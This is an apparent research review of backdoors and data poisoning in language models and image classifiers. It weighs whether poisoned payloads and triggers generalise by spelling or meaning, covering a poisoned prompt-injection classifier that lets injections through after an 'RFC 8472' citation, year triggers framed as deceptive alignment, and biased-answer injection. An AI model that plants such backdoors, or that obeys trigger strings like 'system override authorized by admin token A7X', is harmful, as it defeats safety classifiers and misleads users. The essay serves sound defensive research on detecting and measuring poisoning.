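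Ecologists often describe diversity with Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to common and rare species. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains three of them. The Hill number of order 0 is the number of species, regardless of how common they are. The number of order 1 weights species in proportion to their abundance, and the number of order 2 gives more weight to common species and very little to rare ones. If p is the share of a species in the sample, the number of order 2 is one divided by the sum of p² over all species. Each Hill number is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity.

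In the two-model example, the Hill number of order 0 is seven for both models. The other two Hill numbers are also seven for the model that wrote all its names equally often, but only 3.8 and 3.4 for the model that rarely wrote unseen names, which is close to the three names it had memorised. A large difference between the order 0 and order 2 numbers would therefore suggest that many of the distinct entities appeared only rarely.

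Hill numbers do not show whether the common entities came from the poison, so an evaluator would also need the share of successful outputs that contain an unseen member. Parikh uses a similar rate, the share of a model's answers that no other model gave, for a different purpose. Most models gave 768 answers, so one unusual answer changes this rate by only 0.13 percentage points. For the poems, it would be best to count each entity once per poem, because the training examples mentioned the same entity five times. A model might therefore write 2008 five times in one poem, which should not count as five separate choices.

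### Birds, singers and the role of variety

The ten poisoned training poems contained seven different years but only three birds, three singers and two countries. The greater variety of years may have made it easier for the models to learn that the year could change, so the results do not show that years are naturally easier to generalise than birds or countries.

Birds and singers are easier to compare, since the poison contained three of each. The models wrote nine of the 19 other possible birds and four of the 83 other possible singers. The larger number of successful poems for birds is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model that used 12 birds evenly would almost always include all or nearly all of them across 64 poems.

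A spelling rule could explain the new years but would not easily explain most of the new birds and countries. Most bird names look nothing like "eagle", "parrot" or "swan", and "Honduras" and "Panama" share no word with "Guatemala" or "Costa Rica".

Sun and colleagues suggest that singers' names vary too much in token structure for a model to form a rule from three examples. Variation in spelling cannot be the whole explanation, because the models named new birds even though birds' names are also dissimilar. Compared with birds, singers have full names with several parts and form a much larger category, and the attack was weaker. The experiment does not separate the effects of these factors.

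Sun and colleagues report the same contrast on both story tasks, where the novelty rate stayed above 85% for years and remained low for singers. If the poison for the stories also contained about seven different years, 85% is close to the 87.5% expected from even drawing. The lower success on these tasks does not by itself affect the expected novelty rate. The researchers do not give the numbers of distinct years and singers for the stories, so one cannot calculate the coverage.

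These counts include only words and names in the lexicon. The search required an exact match with a whole word or name, so it would miss "1980s" and "Guatemalan". It would also miss 1969 and Mexico, which fall outside the chosen categories. This matters most for singers, where the lexicon covered only male pop singers. A model that had learned the broader rule "mention a famous musician" might write poems about Taylor Swift, and these would count as failed attacks.

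## Other explanations for the unseen entities

A model can write a year that was absent from the poisoned data without having learned a category. Poems sometimes contain dates even without poisoning, and a model that has learned to write "19" or "20" followed by two digits will produce many new years. The search for listed entities can also miscount other things as years. The published results limit some of these explanations but don't exclude all of them.

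### Years that would have appeared without the poison

*PoisonForge* (Sun et al.) reports how often the models wrote the payload before fine-tuning, but only for the non-target tasks. It gives no such rate for poems or stories, where a writer has far more freedom to mention a year or a bird. It also gives no rate for models fine-tuned on the thousand ordinary examples alone.

Even a low natural rate of mentioning years could explain much of the variety in the outputs. Suppose a clean model put a year into 10% of its 500 poems and chose those 50 years uniformly at random from 1970 to 2025. On average, it would write about 33 different years, about 29 of them absent from the poison. The poisoned models wrote 32 unseen years on average, so the number of distinct years is weak evidence without a baseline.

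The frequency of unseen years is better evidence. Based on the most common years, an estimated minimum of 35% of successful poems mentioned unseen years, or about 27% of all 500 poems. A clean model would have to mention unseen years that often to account for the result.

Failed attacks suggest that the natural rate is lower, at least for two of the models. The success rate includes any years that a model would have written anyway, so the natural rate cannot be higher than the success rate unless the poison made the model less likely to mention years. With full fine-tuning, the average success rate was 2.1% for Qwen-2-7B and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. If these averages give equal weight to the two modes and the four categories, category-mode runs for years make up one-eighth of the total. Their success rate was then at most eight times the average, or about 17% for Qwen and 23% for Llama. For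 Gemma-2-9B, the average was 9.0%, so the limit is 72%, which is too high to be useful.

The follow-up, *Localize-and-Detect*, includes a more direct check, but its lists are narrower, holding only the category members that occurred in the poison. On the prompts used to measure attack success, at most 3.3% of the original model's responses contained a listed member of the target category, and the median was zero. If a list held seven of the 56 years and the model used all years equally often, a 3.3% rate for the listed years would mean that about 26% of responses contained a year. The check therefore shows that the original model rarely wrote the poisoned years, but the model may have written other years more often.

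Natural mentions are a less serious problem for singers and countries. Singers appeared in only 12.7% of poems even after the stronger category-mode attack, so they cannot be common in ordinary poems. On the stories based on facts, countries appeared in just 1.2% of responses after one category-mode attack on Qwen-2-7B.

### A style that attracts dates

The ceilings from failed attacks apply to models that learned little from the poison. A successful attack could also change how a model writes, and the new style might lead it to mention more years. The models also learned what a poem should look like from the poisoned poems, which were the only poems in the fine-tuning data. When the chosen entity did not fit the topic, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested connecting it through an example, an analogy or a brief contextual reference. A model that had learned to fill its poems with anecdotes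 might include the years in which some of those anecdotes took place.

Models pick up incidental features of the poison. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the model that kept writing "Costa Rica" also used the word "shiny" in 74% of its responses, although the word occurred in only three of its ten poisoned examples and in none of the thousand ordinary ones. The follow-up's method for detecting poisoning searches for strings that recur in the poisoned model's responses but not in the original model's. It detected 17 of the 36 Llama models trained in category mode. For 12 of those 17, only words other than the payload recurred often enough to reveal the attack.

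If style explains the unseen years, models poisoned with birds, countries or singers should also write more years than clean models, since GPT-4o wrote their training poems under similar instructions. Sun and colleagues trained many such models for the poem task, so they could test this by counting the years in those models' existing outputs. They would need to check that the training poems about birds, countries and singers contained no years.

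### The large gap on the story task

When models expanded summaries into stories, the attack success rate for years was much higher in category mode (82.3%) than in fixed mode (23.2%). Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to writing patterns specific to the task, which can favour a general rule over memorising one string. But the same gap could appear if unpoisoned models also often include years in their stories.

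Let b be the natural rate, meaning the share of stories in which a clean model writes a year, and suppose the poison adds a year to a share p of the others. The success rate in category mode is then b + (1 − b)p. If the poison works equally well in both modes, and clean models almost never write 1997, p is 23.2%. The natural rate would then have to be about 77% to produce a success rate of 82.3%.

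That would be a high rate, but no published result excludes it. The summaries average 35 words, and some may contain a year that the model repeats. *PoisonForge* does not mention removing such cases from the success rate. A less extreme explanation is that models already tend to date events and the poison strengthens this tendency. A fairly small change would then be enough to make the models write many unseen years.

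For poems, where the rates were 77.9% and 64.5%, the same calculation gives a natural rate of about 38%. This is above the ceilings of 17% for Qwen-2-7B and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, so natural mentions probably do not explain all of category mode's advantage on that task. The short titles also leave little room for a year that the model could copy.

### How to subtract the baseline

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) define a correction for a similar problem in *Inoculation Adapters*. They studied how to train a model on data that shows both a desired and an undesired trait without the model learning the undesired one. Some methods left behind what they call surprising backdoors, prompts that bring out the undesired trait without asking for it. A prompt may also bring out the trait in a model that has not been fine-tuned, so a high score after training does not prove that training created a backdoor.

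Their measure of backdoor strength compares two changes. Let U(P, M) be how strongly model M shows the undesired trait under prompt P, and let N be a neutral prompt. For a trained model T and the untouched model B, the strength is

[U(P, T) − U(N, T)] − [U(P, B) − U(N, B)].

The first bracket is the change that the prompt causes in the trained model, and the second is the change it causes in the original model. Riché and colleagues define this measure but plot uncorrected scores, so readers have to make the comparison themselves. In one of their experiments, a model trained with their method wrote in capitals slightly more when prompts mentioned capital letters. The original model showed the same increase, so they did not count it as a new backdoor.

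For the poisoned poems, the request for a poem replaces P and the non-target tasks replace N. Suppose a poisoned model writes a year in 78% of poems and 0.5% of other responses, while a clean model does so in 15% and 0%. The corrected effect is 77.5 minus 15, or 62.5 percentage points. Subtraction can understate the effect when the natural rate is high. If clean models really put a year in 77% of the stories, the corrected effect on that task would be about 5 points, even though the poison would have added a year to almost a quarter of the stories that would otherwise have lacked one.

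A model that has not been fine-tuned is also an incomplete baseline, because ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour too. Riché and colleagues trained a reference model on data that showed only the desired trait. Prompts that openly requested the undesired trait could elicit it in this model too, though less strongly than in the other models. They suspect that fine-tuning in general had weakened the model's refusals. If an effect also appears in a cleanly fine-tuned model, one cannot attribute it to the undesired data.

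### Spelling or meaning

Even if the poison caused the models to output unseen years, they may have learned a pattern of digits. Every year in the lexicon begins with 197, 198, 199, 200, 201 or 202. A model that kept the first three digits of a poisoned year and varied the last would produce up to ten years from each poisoned one. It could produce every year from 1980 to 2009 from the poisoned years 1987, 1998 and 2004, including 2003 and 2008, which were among the most common in the outputs. The year 2013 was also common and could not come from those three, but the poison contained four other years, one of which may have been from the 2010s.

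The success rate rules out the simplest spelling rule, which is to choose evenly among four-digit numbers starting with 19 or 20. The lexicon covers 56 of the 200 numbers from 1900 to 2099, so a model that put one such number into every poem would succeed about 28% of the time, far below the observed 77.9%. The poisoned models therefore strongly favoured recent years. They may have learned that the numbers were dates, but recent years are also common in ordinary text, so a spelling rule combined with the models' existing tendency to write common years would have a similar result.

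The unseen birds are better evidence of a category rule, because most of their names do not resemble those in the poison. But birds are a common subject in poetry, and there is no baseline for how often they would appear without poisoning. A baseline matters less for countries, because their natural rate is probably low, but the unseen countries may have appeared in very few poems.

Some unseen countries might also appear only because the poem mentions a seen one. A model that had memorised Guatemala could mention Honduras in the same poem because the two are neighbours, without having learned to use Honduras as a payload. Each poisoned poem used a single country throughout, which should make such mixtures less likely, but *PoisonForge* does not report how often they occurred. Counting unseen countries only in poems with no seen country would rule out this explanation.

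### Where the category ends

The fixed lists also hide any rule broader than the intended category, such as one that leads a model to write about Brazil or salmon. In category mode with five mentions, about 41% of the country poems and 49% of the bird poems were failures. The failed poems may contain no payload at all, or many entities from just outside the category.

The list of years does not include every year. A poem that mentions 1850 contains a year, so a model that wrote it would have generalised correctly but received no credit, because 1850 is not on the list. Over-generalisation would mean inserting a number such as 1850 as a quantity, or inserting other expressions of time.

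The lists even omit some entities that the attacks used. *Localize-and-Detect* reports that the singer list in *PoisonForge* does not include Justin Bieber, who appeared with Bruno Mars and Ed Sheeran in the follow-up's own poisoned verse. Attacks on a dialogue task used the years 1901 and 1905, but the year list starts at 1970. If the original poisoned poems also named Bieber, the true success rate of the attack on singers was higher than 12.7%. The poison would also have contained more than three singers, because the published count of distinct singers includes only names on the list.

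For the follow-up, the researchers instead built their lists from the poisoned responses. They used software that recognises people's names and kept the famous male pop singers. For birds they used the names in a large dictionary database, and for years they accepted any number from 1000 to 2099. They applied this procedure only to the training data. Applying it to the models' outputs, and keeping the items that fall outside each category, could show how far each rule extends.

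### What the search counts as a match

Exact matching can count words that don't refer to a listed entity. The number in "2000 stars" would match the year list, and a poem about the explorer Francis Drake would match the singer list if that list includes "Drake" as a single name. When preparing the lists for the follow-up, Sun and colleagues rejected similar cases, including a toy kite and the name of a story character. Ambiguous names seem to have had little effect in the follow-up. When the researchers removed bird names with another common meaning, only one Llama model dropped below the 60% threshold for a successful attack, and it had been exactly at 60%.

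Matching can also miss real successes. A poem about eagles would count as a failure unless the bird list in *PoisonForge* includes plurals, which the follow-up did count.

Capital letters may have made fixed mode look weaker than it was. The poisoned examples in this mode contained the word in capitals, as in "GUATEMALA", but the search for countries and singers was case-sensitive. If the search looked only for "Guatemala" and the models copied the capitals, it would have missed many successes. It still found Michael Jackson in about half of the poems, so either the models often switched to normal spelling or the code handled capitals in a way that the description leaves out. The released code should show which. If the search did miss cases, the small advantage of category mode for countries could be an artefact. The comparison for years is unaffected because digits have no capitals.

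The singer list is reported with two different sizes, which suggests that there were two versions. It is unclear whether the success rates and the counts of distinct singers are based on the same version, but the difference in size hardly affects the coverage of unseen singers.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful control would be a clean model that learned to write the same kind of poem. The follow-up includes clean models trained on examples of the target task with their original responses. Sun and colleagues used them to check their detection method for false alarms. That method scores each recurring string separately, so it would not flag a model that wrote a different year in every poem. To measure how often years appear without poisoning, they could train a model on ten GPT-4o poems with the same titles and lengths but no years, then count every year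 in its outputs.

*Inoculation Adapters* shows why the choice of control matters. The method adds a small set of weights that already produces the undesired trait, so that the model has less need to learn it. Riché and colleagues replaced these with random weights of the same overall size and found no benefit. Weights trained on an unrelated trait did reduce the undesired trait in several experiments, though less than the original weights did. With only the random control, the researchers would have attributed the whole effect to the content of the trait. In a poisoning experiment, poems with a payload from another category would similarly reveal effects that any ten unusual poems might have.

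The poison should also include the same number of distinct members from each category, so that differences in variety cannot explain the results. Using three from each would leave four unseen countries to test. The researchers should repeat this with several sets of examples, since changing the examples greatly affected some success rates. They could also try singers with one-word stage names to see whether long names were the obstacle.

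Invented sets of words could separate spelling from meaning:

| Words in the poison | Shared spelling | Shared meaning | Likely explanation if unseen members appear more often than in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, 1998, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Token-pattern rule or category rule |
| carbon, cargo, carpet | Yes | No | Token-pattern rule |
| eagle, parrot, swan | No | Yes | Category rule |
| gravel, invoice, lantern | No | No | Change of style or other side effect |

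The last set needs its own list of unseen words, chosen in advance and about as common as the poisoned ones. The words are unrelated, so a model cannot infer the rest of the list from three of them. Any increase in the model's use of the unseen words would show how much the poison changes its vocabulary in general.

Entities just outside the intended category would test where a learned rule stops applying. Riché and colleagues tested prompts in a similar way, using probes that kept the original prompt's sentence structure, keywords or subject but did not ask for the undesired trait. For payloads, an evaluator could cut off a generated poem just before the country's name and compute the probability of each possible continuation in the poisoned model and in a clean one. If the model learned the intended category, poisoning should raise the probabilities of Honduras and Panama much more than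 those of Mexico and Colombia. This test would also detect countries whose probability is too low for them to appear in 500 poems.

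## Whether related triggers also set off the backdoor

Travis Lelle's May 2026 preprint, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, uses ten groups of strings to test what a poisoned model reacts to. The counts of years, birds and singers concern what such a model writes.

### One RFC citation and its relatives

Lelle used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model with public weights, to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The model labels each input INJECTION or BENIGN. To poison the 546 training examples, Lelle copied some of the injections, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled the copies benign. RFCs are numbered documents that include the internet's technical standards. The original injections stayed in the data with the correct label, so only the citation distinguished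 the copies from the originals.

Lelle then put each of 42 prefixes in front of the 60 injections in the test set. Each column of the table shows how often a single model labelled the injections benign, averaged over the prefixes in each group.

| Group of prefixes | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trained trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
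| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Other technical authorities without one | 6% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| Section numbers without an authority | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
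| Claims of authority | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor almost as often as the trained one, which rules out pure memorisation. Citations of other authorities in the same format, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", triggered it only 17% of the time. If the model had learned to react to any technical citation, this rate should have been about as high as the rate for new RFCs. The section number mattered little. Leaving it out of an RFC citation lowered the rate from 96% to 90%, and adding one to a citation of another authority did not raise the rate.

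This is roughly what a token-pattern rule predicts. In the earlier bird example, a new RFC citation corresponds to the "golden eagle" and an ISO standard to the "heron". Lelle had expected a format rule because a small LoRA update might encode it more easily than an exact eight-token sequence.

These rates need little baseline correction because the unpoisoned model labelled almost none of the prefixed injections benign. The model trained with 50 poisoned examples missed 10% of injections without a prefix, but only 3% with a random phrase in front. An unfamiliar prefix seems to make the classifier more likely to flag an injection, so the fairest comparison for the 17% for other authorities is the 3% for random phrases.

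### What the letters "RFC" can and cannot show

The trigger still worked every time Lelle wrote "rfc" in lower case or joined the letters to the number, as in "RFC8472". Such changes usually alter how a tokeniser splits the text, so the model did not depend on one exact token. Lelle suggests that the model's internal representations of these variants may be nearly the same.

RFCs are also a category, and they have the same drawback as years, because every citation of an unseen member looks like a citation of a seen one. A model that had learned to react to internet standards documents would respond to the new citations just as a model that looks for the letters "RFC" would. An evaluator could tell the two apart by naming a standard without the letters, such as "the HTTP Semantics standard" for RFC 9110, and by using the letters in another sense, as in the name of a rugby football club. None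 of the ten groups does this. The experiment therefore rejects a category rule covering all technical authorities, but not one covering only RFCs.

Some evidence also suggests that the model responded weakly to meaning. Phrases citing other technical authorities set off the backdoor more often than random phrases did, and in a separate test "as per ISO 27001 Annex A" set it off 35% to 38% of the time. The word "per" probably doesn't explain this, because some of the legal citations and plain section numbers also began with "per", and those groups reached only 5%. The model may have treated ISO standards as somewhat similar to RFCs, or it may have reacted to capital letters followed by a number. Either way, the effect was small compared with the response to RFCs.

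### Does the model memorise first and generalise later?

New RFCs set off the backdoor more often as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 15 examples, new RFCs worked 16% of the time and the trained trigger 25%. The rates were 26% and 53% with 20 examples, and 92% and 100% with 25. Lelle interprets this as a change from memorising the string to recognising the RFC reference as the training signal becomes stronger.

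The data only partly fit this account. New RFCs were 64% as effective as the trained trigger with 15 examples but only 49% as effective with 20, so the ratio fell before it rose. The comparison also uses only one model for each number of examples, and results vary a lot between models trained on the same number. Across three runs with 20 examples, the trained trigger worked 73% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and the model in the table was below that average.

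A ceiling on the success rate could also produce the apparent change. Suppose the difficulty of disguising an injection follows a bell curve, and a new RFC's effect is always 0.7 standard deviations weaker than the trained one's. The new RFC would then work on 27% of injections when the trained one works on 53%, and on 95% when the trained one works on 99%. The new RFC's rates are close to the 26% and 92% that Lelle measured, even though the calculation assumes no change from memorisation to abstraction.

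The same assumption predicts a rate of 8% for new RFCs with 15 examples, half of what Lelle found. New RFCs therefore set off the backdoor relatively often when the model was trained on the least poison, which is when it should have depended most on memorisation. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels, instead of counting labels, would avoid the ceiling.

Lelle's results for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B give the account more support. This model needed less poison, and the trained trigger worked 96% of the time after 15 examples. After 20 examples, the trained trigger worked every time, but 20 other prefixes worked only 15.3% of the time on average. Five of the 20 were RFC citations, and even if the other 15 prefixes never worked, those five can have worked at most 61% of the time on average. The model had therefore learned the exact trigger completely but responded less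 to related ones.

However, the response did not broaden steadily with more poison. The same calculation gives a maximum of 75% for the other RFCs with 35 examples, although the averages with 25 and 50 examples are high enough that all five could have worked nearly every time. These results again come from one model for each number of examples, so it would take several runs to show whether the range of triggers grows in two stages.

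If small LoRA updates make a model more likely to learn compact rules, lower ranks should produce broader triggers. Lelle varied the rank and found that 25 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But the published results for ranks 8 and 32 cover only the trained trigger, so they don't show whether a lower rank broadens the trigger.

### The same poison in a different model

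Lelle repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, using the same data and trigger and 25 poisoned examples. In two of three training runs, the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time on the trained trigger in this test. These two models reacted to the first word of the trigger, "per", rather than to "RFC".

| Prefixes | Number of prefixes | Unpoisoned model | First poisoned model | Second poisoned model |
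|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with the word "per" in lower case | 14 | 1% | 96% | 89% |
| "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" | 1 | 0% | 90% | 85% |
| "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" | 1 | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| All others | 25 | 0% | 10% | 6% |

The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" was meant as a meaningless control, but it sets off the backdoor because Llama's tokeniser starts "perfunctory" with the same "per" token that opens the trigger. It corresponds to the eagle ray in the earlier example. The trained trigger almost stopped working in capitals, although its meaning was unchanged. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the model learned a token-pattern rule.

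The averages for the ten groups depended mostly on how many prefixes in each group happened to begin with "per". In the two models, technical authorities without a section number set off the backdoor 59% and 54% of the time, legal citations 48% and 45%, and other RFC citations with a section number only 26% and 21%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the models had learned a broad category of formal citations, with RFCs as a strange exception. Evidence for a category rule is therefore weak unless the evaluator has checked which words the test items share with the poison.

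Lelle sorted the prefixes by their first word after seeing the results, so a test on new prefixes would help confirm the pattern. The test could include words such as "perhaps", which a tokeniser may keep whole, to see whether the models react to the token or to the letters. It could also put "per" in the middle of a prompt, because the trigger always came first in the training data and the models may have learned the word, its position or a combination of the two.

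It is unclear why Qwen reacted to "RFC" and Llama to "per". Lelle mentions differences in how the tokenisers split the string, how common the words were in pretraining, and how much weight each model gives to the start of a prompt. The same poisoned examples produced backdoors with very different ranges in the two models, so a backdoor's range can't be predicted from the poisoned data alone.

### A trigger made of common words

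In another replication, Lelle returned to Qwen 2.5 1.5B but used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, this trigger worked 79% of the time on average across three runs, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger. Generalisation dropped much more. In the original ten groups, no group average was above 3% in any of the three models.

Some small changes to the trigger phrase weakened the backdoor more than others. In one model, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time. Replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" lowered this to 78%, a drop within the noise for 60 test prompts. Writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. The model had therefore neither memorised the exact string nor reduced the trigger to a single word.

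Prefixes that claimed authority set off the backdoor between 0% and 3% of the time, no better than the random phrases. They are probably the closest in meaning to a trigger about authorisation by an administrator, so a category rule should have covered at least some of them.

Lelle suggests that a model can react to a rare word such as "RFC" on its own, whereas a phrase of common words forces it to use a longer combination. This is plausible for Qwen but doesn't fit Llama, which responded to a common word instead of the rare one. The second trigger is also about twice as long as the first, uses more common words and is about a different subject. Testing a series of triggers that differ in only one respect, such as the same citation with "RFC" replaced by a more familiar abbreviation, would make it easier to identify the cause.

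These experiments all used one classification task and one dataset, and two of the three models were very small. They show that a trigger can generalise by surface form, but not how often this happens in models that write longer responses.

### Years and version numbers

Numbers can be related by meaning as well as appearance, because 2026 is later than 2025 even though the two look similar. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used years as triggers during preference learning, a stage of training in which a model learns which of two responses people prefer. The idea of a year trigger came from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024).

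Every prompt in the training data ended by stating the current year. In 97% of the data, the year was 2022 or 2023 and the preferences were unchanged. In the other 3%, the year was 2024 or 2025 and the preferences were poisoned to make the model give worse responses. Fu and colleagues then tested the model on two earlier and two later years that had not appeared in training, and used a separate model to score how helpful the responses were.

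| Year in the prompt | Role in training | Helpfulness of Llama-3-8B | Helpfulness of Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | None | 63.0 and 63.0 | 62.7 and 62.7 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Clean | 63.0 and 63.2 | 62.9 and 63.1 |
| 2024 and 2025 | Poisoned | 27.5 and 27.2 | 18.8 and 17.9 |
| 2026 and 2027 | None | 28.2 and 32.1 | 18.7 and 18.7 |

Both models divided the years into an earlier and a later group, with the boundary somewhere between 2023 and 2024. They had not simply memorised the poisoned years, because 2026 and 2027 also affected their responses. Their responses were just as helpful in 2020 and 2021 as in 2022 and 2023, so they had not learned to behave normally only in the latter two years.

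Spelling explains this less easily than it explains the response to new RFCs. All eight years begin with the same three digits, so the models had to treat a final 6 or 7 like a 4 or 5, and a final 0 or 1 like a 2 or 3. To do that, they must have learned something about the order of the digits, but not necessarily the idea of a date. A model would give the same results if it compared each new number with the nearest one in its training data, or if it treated years as triggers when they had been rare in its pretraining text.

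Testing more distant years would help separate these explanations. The year 2019 is before the boundary but ends in a high digit, and 2031 is after it but ends in a low one. If the model learned a rule about time, 2031 should trigger the backdoor and 2019 should not, whereas a rule about the last digit should produce the opposite result. Writing the date in words, or mentioning a recent event instead of a year, would test whether the response depends on numerals.

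Fu and colleagues ran the same test with software versions. The clean prompts mentioned versions 0.8 and 0.9, and the poisoned ones mentioned 1.1 and 1.2. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 also lowered the helpfulness of both models, while 0.6 and 0.7 did not. This is weaker evidence that the models respond to meaning, since a model needs only to check whether the version begins with 0 or 1. Oddly, the effect transferred less completely in Llama-3-8B than it did in the test with years. The model's helpfulness fell by about 11 points on average for the poisoned versions and by about 7 for the new ones. In the test with years, it fell by about 36 points for the poisoned years, and by 35 and 31 for the new ones.

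The results for truthfulness are less regular. In Llama-3-8B, the truthfulness score was about 71 for the years up to 2023 and fell to 62 for 2024, 58 for 2025, 53 for 2026 and 52 for 2027. The unseen years had a larger effect than the poisoned ones, which is consistent with a response that grows with distance from the clean years. But Qwen-1.5-14B showed no such trend, and the effect on helpfulness in Llama-3-8B was weakest for 2027.

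Fu and colleagues describe these results as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently after deployment. The experiment supports only part of that idea. It shows a model can extend a learned difference to later dates, but the poisoned data directly taught both models to respond badly on some of those dates. Both models are from 2024, so the exact results may not hold for newer ones.

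The clean examples probably helped shape the rule. They contained the same sentence with other years, so the models could learn that the sentence alone was not the trigger. Lelle added no clean examples with other citations, so nothing in the training data taught Llama not to react to every prompt that began with "per". Adding correctly labelled injections with "per" would probably have narrowed the trigger, though the model might then have reacted to "RFC" instead.

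### How to choose a related trigger

Lelle's results for Llama may also explain why Souly and colleagues found narrow backdoors. Their measure, near-trigger accuracy, is high when a model ignores lookalikes of the trigger, so it depends on which lookalike the evaluator chooses. Lelle's two Llama models would have an accuracy of 92% and 95% with "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" as the near-trigger, but 10% and 15% with "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". An evaluator would be more likely to choose the capitalised string, because it looks far more like the trigger to a person, and would then wrongly conclude that the backdoor was narrow.

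Some papers also use the term "trigger generalisation" to mean that an attack works when repeated with a different trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) presents an attack that uses the word "dormant" and reports that it generalises to "innate" and "recessive". The researchers ran the attack again with each new word, so the result shows that an attacker can choose between triggers, but not that a model poisoned with "dormant" reacts to "recessive". Since the three words are loosely related in meaning, testing each poisoned model on the other two would be a simple way to check whether related triggers also set off the backdoor.

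The choice of trigger also affects how strong a backdoor is. Fu and colleagues compared eight triggers meant to make a model mention Tesla, training and testing separately on each. In Llama-3-8B, the attack raised the frequency of the name by 97 percentage points with "SUDO" but by only 7 with "please". Triggers that didn't fit the surrounding text tended to work better. A test of related triggers should therefore use backdoors of similar strength, because a weak backdoor often fails on its original trigger and may fail on a related one for the same reason.

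Attacks that use a topic as the trigger might provide the missing evidence about whether backdoors respond to meaning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes one such method, called virtual prompt injection. The attacker collects prompts about a topic, such as a politician, and has a capable language model answer them with an added instruction to describe the politician negatively. The attacker then removes the instruction and trains the target model on the original prompts and the biased answers. The trained model gives similar answers to new questions about the politician.

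This shows that a backdoor can work across many questions, but most of them probably contain the politician's name. The model may therefore be reacting to the name, as Qwen reacted to "RFC". To test whether the model responds to meaning, an evaluator could describe the politician without naming them. Questions about other politicians from the same party would show whether the model had learned a broader category.

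An attacker can also make a trigger narrower. The same paper describes the composite backdoor attack, which places several trigger words in different parts of a prompt and activates the backdoor only if all of them are present. A model with this backdoor should not react to a single trigger word as Llama did to "per".

The RFC experiments are also limited as evidence about categories because every poisoned example contained the same citation, so the model had no evidence that the authority could vary. This is equivalent to fixed mode in *PoisonForge*. An experiment equivalent to category mode would poison the model with RFC, ISO and OWASP citations together, giving it a reason to learn what the authorities have in common, and then test it on NIST citations. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a "semantic-pool" trigger alongside a single word and a longer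 phrase, and trains a clean control model for every configuration. Leaving some members of such a pool out of the poison and then testing the model on them would show whether varied triggers teach a category, as varied payloads sometimes seem to do.

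## Evidence from image classifiers and image generators

With image models, researchers can measure how similar two concepts are before poisoning either one. A neural network turns each picture or prompt into a long list of numbers called an internal representation, and similar pictures or prompts usually get similar lists. Researchers can then poison one concept and check whether the concepts closest to it change more than distant ones.

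### A backdoor for a thousand classes

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) planted a backdoor that covers all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs. Each class has its own trigger, and adding that trigger to any picture should make the classifier output that class.

A trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares in the corner of the picture. The colours encode how another image model represents the class. Schneider and colleagues averaged that model's representations of 25 pictures per class, reduced each average to 30 numbers, and coloured each square according to whether its number was above or below the mean of all classes. Similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, will therefore tend to have similar grids. For comparison, the researchers also ran the attack with a random pattern of coloured squares for each class.

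| Poisoned images | Images per class | ASR, grids based on similarity | ASR, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |

With random patterns, learning the trigger for one class doesn't help the classifier learn any other, so it has to memorise all 1,000. Eight images per class were enough for this, but five were not. The classifier learned the random patterns late in training, after it had started to overfit. It learned the similarity-based grids gradually from the start, and two images per class were enough for most of them. In the largest test, 12,000 poisoned images made up 0.15% of a dataset with 6,000 classes. The success rate was 47% with the grids and 0.02% with random patterns.

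These results suggest that poisoning some classes made the attack more effective on others. To isolate this effect, Schneider and colleagues put exactly one poisoned image in each of 100 classes, then added increasing amounts of poison to the other 900. The success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, although each still had only one poisoned image. With random patterns, adding more poison to the other 900 classes had no effect on the 100.

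The transfer hardly depended on how many other classes were poisoned. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, success on the 100 classes was 72.8% when the rest of the poison covered 900 classes and 67.7% when it covered only 100. A class probably has fewer similar classes among 100 others than among 900, so this small drop suggests that the transfer doesn't require poisoning a very similar class. However, when only 100 other classes were poisoned, each contained about 45 poisoned images instead of five, which may have made up for having fewer similar classes.

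This is clear evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the classifier learned a token-pattern rule or a category rule. The attackers gave similar classes similar triggers, as if the names of all birds of prey ended in the same letters. The classifier may have learned what each square stands for, which would let it respond to a new combination of squares. That is real generalisation, but words in ordinary text rarely encode categories so regularly. The 100 classes were also not completely unseen, because each had one poisoned image. That image had almost no effect by itself, but it may have been necessary, and a test with no poisoned images in those classes would show whether it was.

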